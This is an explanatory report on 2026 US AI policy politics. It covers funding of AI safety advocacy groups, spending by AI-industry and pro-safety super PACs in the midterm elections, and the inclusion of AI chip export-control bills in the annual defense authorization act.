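The crisis the center had prepared for arguably came a year later, with the Hugging Face breach. By then Obernolte and Trahan had published their own draft with audits and emergency orders, so Congress already had a text to work from. But the center's bill had solved at least one problem that theirs left open. Green-Lowe points out that it let the new office update the technical thresholds as algorithms became more efficient, while the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise them but not lower them.

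### Research or advocacy

Green-Lowe thinks the center closed partly because AI safety funders overvalue research. He used job titles and staff biographies to count about 202 full-time researchers on US AI governance and 56 advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He left out the center's own ten staff, who were about to lose their jobs. He didn't publish the list because some organizations on it prefer not to attract attention. Many researchers also brief officials, but he estimated that there would still be nearly three researchers per advocate after allowing for this.

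He argues that the value of this work is roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of the ideas and P is the power of the advocacy behind them. If P is close to zero, better ideas achieve almost nothing. If Q and P each grow in proportion to the number of people working on them, splitting the same 258 people equally between the two would raise Q × P by about 48%.

That supports a large shift toward advocacy, but Green-Lowe wants advocates to outnumber researchers. The formula justifies that only if extra research loses value faster than extra advocacy. He argues that the 200th study of AI risk does little good if only 60 advocates can use it. But extra advocacy loses value too. Aides have limited time for meetings, and research on lobbying suggests that most campaigns change nothing.

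*Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* argues that funders no longer need to wait for more research because several policies are clearly better than nothing, such as making a developer get a second opinion from an auditor, insurer or regulator before release. This argument is persuasive for the general idea of audits but less so for statutory text, where two words such as "single incident" can decide whether a law covers a disaster. Finding such problems takes very applied research.

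People in the field have made several replies:

- The center had problems of its own. The former employee wrote that it had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and lost two founding members early over its direction. After talking to people who knew the funders, he gave these mistakes more weight than before. Green-Lowe blames funders for reading too much into one founder's departure, which he says was mostly for private reasons.
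- When every large funder rejects a group, they may know something that they won't say publicly. A small donor who steps in could be funding the group for exactly the wrong reason.
- Advocacy can do lasting damage, while bad research usually just wastes money. One reader of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* argued that working with the Biden administration had turned Republicans against AI safety. Green-Lowe agreed that one-party advocacy was careless, and recommended supporting only bills with sponsors from both parties.
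- Another reader wrote that many people see technical research as a more plausible bet than trying to out-lobby a rich industry, since companies will adopt safety methods that work. He found neither side's argument conclusive and wanted funders to pay for both. Green-Lowe had no quarrel with technical research, only with the balance between policy research and advocacy, and the reader then agreed with him.

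Green-Lowe's complaint about secrecy is stronger. He had helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, where applicants knew in advance how many points each result would earn. AI safety funders gave him no such criteria, and one reviewer admitted relying mainly on what people in Washington had said. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told him that the cost-effectiveness of AI safety grants was so hard to estimate that funders mostly had to use their judgment.

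A points system could easily reward groups for meeting with aides even if the meetings didn't change a bill, because meetings are much easier to count than their effects. But funders could have told the center what they expected without a formula, and Green-Lowe says he might then have changed course or declined the job.

### Dependence on a few donors

With so few large funders, one bad year can close a group that needs long relationships with congressional offices. Donors' preferences also affect which politicians the groups can reach. After the 2024 election, a member of Open Philanthropy's AI policy team wrote that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some right-of-center advocacy. He said other donors had millions of dollars available for such work and that good proposals were scarcer than money. Some people in the field doubted this and thought Good Ventures' reluctance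 discouraged people from starting conservative groups. A shortage of these groups matters because any safety bill will need Republican votes in the Senate next year.

Some of the donors also have a financial interest in the industry. Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Tallinn says his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that well-known founders would have raised the money anyway, but even if they would have, an investor still gains when the company does well.

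Several groups have backed proposals that would hurt Anthropic, which suggests that these stakes don't control what the groups propose. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the Center for AI Policy, whose bill would have let officials block any developer's model. Encode co-sponsored a California safety bill that Anthropic wanted weakened. The Open Philanthropy staff member said its grantees often advocate policies that nearly all frontier developers oppose.

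Funders who sincerely trust some AI companies may choose grantees who share that trust, and groups that don't share it may never grow large enough for anyone to notice. This subtler influence is harder to rule out, because a list of successful grantees would not include those groups.

Industry-funded groups should face the same test, and their funders have a more direct interest. An association that depends on dues from Google and Meta is unlikely to campaign for rules that both companies oppose.

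Critics can use a safety group's funding against it even if the donors never interfere, as the dispute over Horizon's fellows showed. Green-Lowe says some groups present themselves as general policy institutes to avoid controversy or attacks from politicians such as Ted Cruz. He thinks this is a mistake, because offices that notice will trust the group less, and offices that don't will have no reason to call it when an AI emergency comes. But he also found that when he openly raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, aides stared blankly and soon ended the meeting, while when he proposed mandatory audits, they invited him back. A little over a year after the center closed, Sanders and Casar introduced a bill for such a pause.

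## Campaign money and the 2026 midterm elections

Because charities may not do election work, donors who want to shape AI policy through elections give to other kinds of organizations. In the 2026 midterms, two camps spent more than $70 million on races for Congress. One wants less regulation of AI and the other wants more. Both got much of their money from people who work in AI or invest in it.

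### What campaign law allows

In the 2025–2026 election cycle, one person could give a candidate for Congress at most $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Corporations could not give candidates anything from their own funds. But in 2010 the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that the government may not limit what corporations spend on elections independently of candidates. An appeals court then struck down the limits on contributions to groups that only spend independently. These groups, known as *super PACs*, may raise and spend any amount, but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them.

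Super PACs usually spend most of their money on *independent expenditures*, which are payments for ads, mail and other messages that openly call for the election or defeat of a federal candidate and are not coordinated with a campaign or party. A super PAC's dollar buys less television time than a candidate's, because stations must offer candidates their lowest rates in the weeks before an election but can charge super PACs more.

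Super PACs have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). But a donor can be a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its own donors, so the public may learn only that one organization gave money to another. Critics call this *dark money*. Donations made in the last three weeks before an election also don't appear in the reports until after the vote.

### How a fund can influence members it never opposes

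The AI groups borrowed their approach from the crypto industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, built up a huge fund, used it to punish candidates who favored regulation the industry disliked, and supported allies and potential allies in both parties. In 2024, Fairshake's network spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Banking Committee, and he lost. In July 2025, Congress passed a law on dollar-pegged cryptocurrencies that the industry wanted, with votes from both parties. The spending may have helped, but Republicans had also just won control of Congress, and Trump supported the bill.

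A fund like this can influence members it never spends money against. In a hypothetical example, 100 House members are considering leading an AI safety bill, and a fund can afford to attack five of them. An attack lowers a member's chance of reelection by 10 percentage points. If the fund picks its targets at random, each member has a 5% chance of being attacked, so the expected loss is half a point (0.05 × 10). But if the fund makes it known that it will attack whoever leads the most prominent bill, that member's expected loss is close to 10 points. This threat discourages members from going first, and the fund doesn't have to spend anything on attacks unless someone does.

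Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thinks both AI networks were partly sending signals to politicians. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that one network was warning politicians not to regulate AI without the industry's input, while the other was promising to support those who did. Politicians who believed the promise would have less reason to fear the warning.

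Deterrence is hard to measure because there is no record of bills that members were afraid to introduce. In September, 107 House Democrats signed a letter asking for votes on AI safeguards, which suggests that the threat didn't silence the party, though signing a letter with 106 colleagues is much less risky than leading a bill.

Crypto may also have been an easier case, because voters who don't care about an issue won't punish a politician for siding with the industry. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, points out that few Americans own cryptocurrency, while anger at AI was growing faster than either party expected.

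### The two main networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025. Its main super PAC passes money to two others, one for each party, and they buy the ads. A few months later, former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to oppose it. Public First has a similar structure.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic super PAC | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
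| Republican super PAC | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $12.5 million each | Anthropic, at least $20 million, not for election use; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Money raised, by its own account | $140 million committed | $80 million by June 2026 |
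| Money raised, from filings | Over $75 million by June 2026 | $12.9 million for its super PACs, an incomplete count |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | $63 million, by its own account |
| Main aim | One national framework that overrides state AI laws | Stronger safeguards, with state laws left in force unless federal ones are adequate |

Andreessen and Horowitz run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman is OpenAI's president, and Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. The filing-based figure for Leading the Future comes from WYSU (2026), and the one for Public First comes from *Public First*, by the tracker Citation Needed. The spending totals come from Bloomberg's post-election account, which NDTV Profit carried.

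The networks' policies are closer than the labels "pro-AI" and "anti-AI" suggest. According to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, both networks accept some safeguards and want to protect children online. They disagree most about whether states may keep their own AI laws.

Anthropic gave its money to the nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that the money not be used to "influence federal elections", according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. The condition stops the nonprofit from passing that money to its super PACs, but the gift can still help them. If Public First Action had planned to spend its own money on public education, it could spend Anthropic's instead and send more of its own to the super PACs. Because elections can't be a 501(c)(4)'s main activity, spending more on education also allows it to spend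 more on elections. Both effects are legal. Anthropic's employees, including Amodei, also gave about $3.2 million directly to the super PACs, by Citation Needed's count.

Reports of Anthropic's total gifts to Public First Action differ. When the nonprofit announced in June that it had raised $80 million, a person familiar with the matter said that Anthropic had given only its original $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). In September, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that half of the $80 million came from Anthropic. A second $20 million gift in July, which Sledge's link to a Reuters report seems to refer to, would explain Anthropic's $40 million, but it would also have raised the nonprofit's total to at least $100 million, making Anthropic's share at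 most 40%.

### Disclosure complaints against both sides

In May 2026 the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint against two super PACs, Think Big and American Mission. The complaint alleges that Think Big sent almost 97% of its payments, and American Mission more than 94%, to two companies that were set up on the same day, use mail centers in Nevada as their addresses and appear to have few or no other clients (Campaign Legal Center, 2026). It argues that the super PACs used the companies to hide the final recipients of more than $10.5 million. If this unproven allegation is true, the public knew who funded the ads but not who made them.

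Public First's critics object to its hidden donors. Transformer calculated in the spring that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to the network's super PACs from donors it wouldn't name. The money couldn't have come from Anthropic's gift, which was restricted. Leading the Future's super PACs named all their donors, so on this point they were more open than Public First's network, which campaigns for transparency. But Build American AI doesn't name its donors either, although it wasn't funding super PACs.

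Federal contractors may not donate to super PACs, and both networks have faced questions about this rule. Transformer reports that the AI search company Perplexity, a contractor, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a legally separate entity. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* suggested that Anthropic's money could reach super PACs through the nonprofit, though the terms of the gift forbid this. Penalties are small. The FEC fined one contractor $56,000 over a $300,000 donation.

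### Other AI groups

Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded by Shaunna Thomas, launched in June 2026 to counter industry groups such as Leading the Future. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, the group spent more than $1 million opposing Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana, both of whom lost. It also spent $300,000 supporting Gomez's opponent, Angela Gonzalez-Torres, and says it will oppose candidates the AI industry backs.

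Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Meta has its own super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, which aims partly to counter state regulation of AI. Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) that White House adviser David Sacks supports, planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to choose whom to back, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

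### The primary in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety requirements for frontier developers. In 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future named him as its first target that November, when he was far behind the leaders in a crowded field. Weigel thought the attack helped Bores because it gave a little-known candidate a powerful enemy to run against.

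Think Big eventually spent about $8 million against Bores. Public First's Democratic super PAC spent about $15 million for him, and all the pro-safety groups together spent $19 million, by Rogelberg's count. On 23 June 2026 Bores lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, 39% to 35%.

The pro-safety groups outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, but Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, also put $10 million behind Lasher. With his money included, the large outside spenders spent about $19 million supporting Bores and $18 million opposing him. The race is a poor example of money failing to win an election because spending was almost even.

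The effect of Leading the Future's $8 million is also unclear. Bores would have tied if 2% of voters had switched from Lasher to him, so even a small effect from the ads could have decided the result. But Lasher was already the favorite, and Bores might have finished further back without the attention the attacks brought him. Bloomberg's $10 million could also have been decisive.

The result probably won't change how the district's representative votes on AI very much. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and promised much the same agenda as Bores. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." But Leading the Future kept the author of a state AI law out of Congress, which may have been its aim if it wanted to warn other legislators.

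The attack on Bores also hurt Leading the Future beyond the money it spent on the ads. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organizers credited to a backlash against super PAC attacks on candidates who favor regulation. Brockman then dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said in October that he wouldn't give again.

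### The general election

Both networks mostly stayed out of close races in the fall. A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He and several people he interviewed thought the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future said instead that money has more effect in primaries, where it can make a candidate known and shape the candidate's views on AI. Both explanations are plausible, but the network's retreat from close races fits the first better.

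The main exception was South Carolina. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on Flint and on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, both of whom lost.

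Public First helped elect Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who each wrote a prominent state AI proposal. It also backed Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, and Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican with a bill on evaluating AI for nuclear risks. Several other Republicans it supported lost. In Florida's 25th district, it spent more than $1.5 million helping Scott Singer win the Republican nomination, but he then lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Think Big had supported in his primary.

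### Why the totals differ

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $185 million | Money that companies and investors put into political groups |
| $117 million | Bloomberg's spending totals for the two networks, added together |
| $79 million | Spending on 68 House and Senate seats |
| $73 million or $78.5 million | Spending on federal candidates reported by 20 October |
| $50.7 million | The two networks' spending on primaries |

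The largest figure comes from *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a forum post from May 2026. It counts money the groups had received, much of it unspent. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in 2025, but its filings show just over $50 million for that year, according to Texas Tribune (2026).

The Campaign Legal Center's complaint puts Leading the Future's fundraising at $125 million, based on filings, but probably counts some of it twice. It lists $25 million from Andreessen, $25 million from Horowitz and another $50 million from their firm. If the firm's $50 million is the same money as the founders' two gifts, the donations in the complaint total about $75 million, which matches the figure in WYSU's report.

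Bloomberg's figure of at least $54 million for Leading the Future is much higher than the roughly $34 million CNBC found in independent expenditures on federal candidates through 20 October. The larger figure probably includes staff, state races and other costs. The network raised about $75 million and ended the election with just over $20 million, so it paid out about $55 million. The $63 million figure for Public First comes from the group itself. CNBC found only $39 million from all the groups that favor stronger safeguards, so the $63 million presumably includes a lot of spending by the nonprofit, such as public education.

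The CNBC figures summarized in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* don't quite add up. Both sides' primary and general-election spending comes to $73 million, but the stated total is $78.5 million. The $58.1 million spent on primaries is 74% of the higher total, as the summary says, so the missing $5.5 million must be outside the primaries. The best range for spending meant to elect or defeat members of Congress is $73 million to $79 million.

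### Why win rates don't measure influence

According to Bloomberg, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future supported won (about 85%), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (about 59%). Two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled when Bloomberg published these numbers. The gap is mostly because Leading the Future picked safer candidates. Many of them held safe seats, and many had no real record on AI.

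Influence on elections is the number of candidates who won minus the number who would have won without the money. If a network supports 40 candidates with a 95% chance of winning each and 8 with a 40% chance each, an average of 41.2 will win (40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.4) even if its ads change no votes. If another network supports 17 candidates with a 50% chance each, an average of 8.5 will win, so 10 wins would be a better result for it than 41 wins would be for the first network. Nobody has published pre-election odds for every candidate the two real networks supported, so how they compare is unknown.

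Giving money to likely winners can still make sense, because the donor may get a friendlier hearing from them in office even if the money doesn't decide the race. This fits the experimental evidence that donors get access to officials. According to Bloomberg's report, access is especially useful for blocking or weakening a bill.

Winning candidates don't always take the positions their backers want, though. Leading the Future's network spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governor's race, but he endorsed state AI regulation that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, wants federal safeguards on AI, which may be compatible with the federal framework the network says it wants.

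### Experiments on persuasion

*The Minimal Effects of Persuasive Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 field experiments, in which campaigns contacted only a randomly chosen group of voters, and added nine new ones. The best estimate of the average effect of this contact on whom people vote for in a general election was zero. Kalla and Broockman found exceptions when a candidate held unusually unpopular views and the campaign worked hard to identify persuadable voters, and when campaigns reached voters long before the election, although those early effects faded.

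Most general-election voters already know which party they prefer, so they learn little from another ad. In a primary, the candidates share a party, and voters may know almost nothing else about them. Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries and in votes on ballot measures. This supports both networks' decision to put most of their money into primaries, and it makes the $4.8 million spent on Graham in the final weeks look like a particularly poor investment.

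Most of these experiments tested visits, phone calls and mail, and there is less evidence about television. Gerber and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, randomly varied when and where the Texas governor Rick Perry's ads ran in early 2006. The ads greatly increased support for him, but most of the increase disappeared within about a week. A group with enough money to keep its ads running until election day may therefore get more from television than one that runs a single early burst.

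None of these experiments tests what happens when two rich groups advertise against each other, as they did in Manhattan. Each side's ads could have worked there even if the net effect was close to zero.

### Exit polls and the national swing

Public First's Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Exit polls give his claim some support. Two-thirds of voters told NBC News that AI would do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in the same poll called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a major factor. Voters also sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

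But these answers don't establish that AI decided many races. The economy, gas prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher among voters' concerns. In a poll of more than 6,000 people before the New York primary, AI ranked 29th among 39 issues. NBC also asked about each issue separately, so people could call several issues major factors even if none of them changed their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans.

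"Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms," in *The Conversation*, offers somewhat better evidence from an August survey of 1,000 adults. People who opposed local data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics. This is still a correlation, and voters already angry with Trump may have turned against data centers because he promoted them.

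A national swing against Republicans is a simpler explanation for most of the results. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and in 2026 Republicans lost them nearly everywhere. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either side of the AI fight lost. If voters had mainly been punishing candidates for being close to the AI industry, the Republicans Public First supported should have done noticeably better than the others. There are too few of them to be sure, but the tally shows no sign that they did.

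Opposing data centers is also different from supporting AI safety proposals. Asked for their reasons, 28% of opponents in the survey mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. A member of Congress could satisfy many of these voters by protecting them from higher power bills, without requiring AI audits. A CNBC poll found that 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passes rules, and 32% didn't.

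### What votes in 2027 could show

Votes in the new Congress will be better evidence of the money's influence than the election results, but only if they are compared with how members would have voted without the money. Both networks chose candidates who already leaned their way, so a member's vote with a network doesn't show that the money had an effect.

Researchers would learn more from how members' positions changed. Suppose support for overriding state AI laws rises from 60% to 70% among returning members whom Leading the Future helped, and from 60% to 68% among similar members whom it didn't help. The network's money could then account for about 2 points of the rise, not 10. Researchers could make the same comparison for Public First and support for mandatory audits. With only a few dozen members in each group, they could detect only large effects.

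If campaign money deters members, the effect should show up earlier, in who agrees to lead bills. If members from competitive districts sign letters and cosponsor AI safety bills but leave the lead role to colleagues in safe seats, that would be consistent with fear of a super PAC, although members in close races tend to be cautious anyway. Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028, and the $20 million it has left could pay for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members to fear voters more than that money. A recorded vote on audits would test his prediction, particularly among Republicans who won narrowly in places that voted to restrict data centers.

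## The annual defense bill and AI chip export controls

Congressional leaders have agreed to put three chip bills into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), so members may never vote on them separately. Most will have to accept or reject them along with roughly $1.15 trillion of defense policy. In 2025 the Senate passed a different chip bill as part of the NDAA, but negotiators later removed it.

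### Why sponsors use the defense bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for more than half a century, and the Senate Armed Services Committee counts this year's as the 66th. The bill authorizes military spending and sets policy for the armed forces. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, this year's bill also includes a pay raise for service members. Few members of Congress want to vote against that, so a proposal in the final text is almost as likely to become law as the defense bill itself.

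Many of the attached proposals have little to do with the military. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) supports a short extension of the Export-Import Bank, a bill against organized retail crime, and the renewal of a law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. That law is due to expire in December 2026, so its supporters need a bill that will pass on time. According to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), the House also attached a voting bill, the SAVE America Act.

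The president faces similar pressure to accept the package. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who expects Trump to sign the bill with almost anything in it because he wants more defense spending and money for the Iran war. West is probably right, but Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him on New Year's Day.

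Trump could kill the bill this time without facing an override if it reaches him after about 22 December. The current Congress would then end before his ten days to sign or veto the bill run out, and the bill would die if he did not sign it.

### How a provision gets in or out

| Step | Who can remove a provision | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Committee versions | The chair, who prepares the draft, or a majority of the committee | The House markup; in the Senate, mainly the finished bill |
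| Floor amendments | The House Rules Committee before debate, or a majority of either chamber | Amendments, debate and recorded votes |
| Negotiation of the final text | The four Armed Services leaders and the party leaders | Leaks and public statements |
| Approval by other committees | Usually the chair or senior minority member of the committee of jurisdiction | Nothing official |
| Final vote | Nobody; a chamber can only reject the whole bill | The full text, often for only a few days, and the votes |

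The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defense bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, after a 14-hour markup, MeriTalk reports. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version by 18 to 9 that month, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Chip exports are the responsibility of two other committees, House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking.

The House Rules Committee can change the bill before debate starts. According to *House Report 119-255*, it replaced the Armed Services Committee's text of last year's NDAA and waived all points of order (objections that a bill breaks House rules). This year, House members could debate a single amendment for up to 10 minutes and a bundle for up to 40, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. The House passed its version on 22 July.

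Senators file far more amendments than the Senate can debate. One issue of the Congressional Record lists amendments with numbers up to at least 6668, many of them "ordered to lie on the table", which means they are on file but may never get a vote. The senators managing the bill combine widely acceptable amendments into a single *manager's amendment*. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' bills in mid-October, when the Senate's was still the committee version.

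The chairs and senior minority members of the two Armed Services committees lead the talks on the final text. This year they are Roger Wicker, Jack Reed, Mike Rogers and Adam Smith. In informal talks, no rule stops them from dropping a provision or adding one that neither chamber passed. By custom, they ask for approval of provisions on other subjects from the committees with jurisdiction over them. A chair such as Tim Scott of Senate Banking can therefore keep a provision out without holding a vote or explaining why.

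The final text of last year's defense bill was more than 3,000 pages long, according to WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025). The Senate approved it on 17 December 2025, and Trump signed it the next day.

### The GAIN AI Act in 2025

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern. Supporters told Senate leaders that it would ease domestic shortages, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025). Nvidia and administration officials argued at the time that sales to China made Chinese companies depend on American technology rather than Huawei's, as Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) reports.

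The Senate passed the act in October as part of its defense bill, and negotiators dropped it in December. Accounts differ on who was responsible. The Star's *Trump’s decision to sell AI chips to China under pressure* (2026) reports that Nvidia persuaded lawmakers to leave it out. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) mentions only White House opposition. Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026) attributes the removal to lobbying by both, and Eastland describes an effort that Nvidia led and the White House backed. The negotiators worked in private, so no vote or published reason shows which mattered more.

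At a hearing in December 2026, the act's sponsor, Republican Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. That figure is probably too high for one bill, since Nvidia reported spending $4.9 million on all its federal lobbying in 2025. Huang had called the act "detrimental" to the United States, but at the hearing he said he didn't remember saying so. He also said that American companies should get the best chips.

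The negotiators were willing to restrict other business with China. The same defense bill wrote limits on American investment in Chinese technology into statute and authorized $150 million to carry them out, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026). Those limits updated existing regulations, while the GAIN AI Act would have imposed a new requirement on Nvidia's sales.

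### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of House Foreign Affairs, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 19 December 2025, soon after the administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. His committee approved it on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. Khawam describes that version in detail. It divided advanced chips into two groups:

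- For chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to notify two committees at least 30 days before approving an export to China or another country of concern. Congress could block the sale by joint resolution.
- For more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's best Blackwell chips, Commerce would have to refuse a license. It would also have to refuse any new chip that fell below the Blackwell level but met the performance thresholds for the first group, so companies couldn't design a slightly weaker product to get around the ban.

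The rule for H200-type chips is weaker than it looks, because the president can veto a joint resolution, and stopping a sale he wanted would normally take two-thirds of both chambers. The act copies this procedure from a law on arms sales. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions under that law, and none has stopped a sale. Notification can still matter, because committees learn of a sale in time to object, and an administration may withdraw the sale to avoid a public fight.

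The January version would also have canceled existing licenses and frozen new ones until the administration gave Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China. In return, approved American cloud companies could have put chips in friendly countries with less paperwork.

The reported length of the Blackwell ban has changed. In January it was at least two years, according to The Star's *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia’s China win* (2026). Lau and colleagues describe a November draft with a permanent ban. By 4 December it was at least 18 months, according to Eastland. If that period started in December 2026, it could end about seven months before Trump leaves office. The latest version also restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centers.

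Trump has repeatedly said that China shouldn't get Blackwell chips, so the ban's main immediate effect would be to stop him from allowing sales if he changed his mind. His administration blocked sales of Nvidia's weaker H20 chips in April 2025, then reversed itself and allowed them in July.

### The Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had said that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. In November, Nvidia decided to require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. That decision makes it harder to argue that no form of tracking can work, though software that a customer agrees to run may not stop a smuggler.

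Under the MATCH Act, American officials would negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan over restricting sales of chipmaking machines to China. The administration would then apply American controls to foreign companies, including the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. An earlier version would have banned these companies from servicing restricted machines already in China. The current version would let them do so with American permission, a small win for the industry. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year.

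### Lobbying and the scandal

A few days before the House committee voted in January, around a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks on the AI OVERWATCH Act over a two-day period. Two of the posts contained the same typo. According to Khawam, the publication Model Republic linked several of the accounts to a firm that had run undisclosed paid campaigns before, but didn't identify who had paid for this one. Mast blamed Nvidia, which has not confirmed any connection. Huang and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had both publicly opposed the bill.

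Anthropic lobbied for the controls. In February, Senator Elizabeth Warren announced a Senate version of the bill with Banks after meeting the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026)). The House committee had already voted by then, so Amodei deserves little credit for the bill's early support. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, because it competes with Chinese developers who would use the chips.

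The House left comparable chip provisions out of the defense bill it passed in July. On 29 October, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer, already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. The Chinese government rejects the espionage claim, and Jensen Huang says he didn't believe she was a spy.

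The Senate's version of the defense bill for fiscal year 2026, passed in October 2025, included the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. Nvidia lobbied against the provision, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met with President Trump and Republican senators in early December. Congress left the provision out of the final bill, which Trump signed that month.

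Huang answered House members' questions in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December and testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. He told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed export controls.

Scott, the last person whose consent the leaders needed, approved the three chip acts for the NDAA shortly before he opened that hearing.

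As of 4 December, none of the three acts was law. Leaders had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports the measures, told Marketplace that there was as much as a 65% chance of at least a couple of them passing. He gave that estimate before news of Scott's approval, which should raise the odds.

### Why 2026 went differently

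| | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | The three chip acts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support before the final talks | Passed the Senate in its defense bill | 42–2 committee vote on AI OVERWATCH; all three in the Senate's proposed text |
| White House | Opposed | Supplied some text, without endorsing the acts |
| Republican leaders | Mostly quiet | Johnson and Thune expected or supported new limits |
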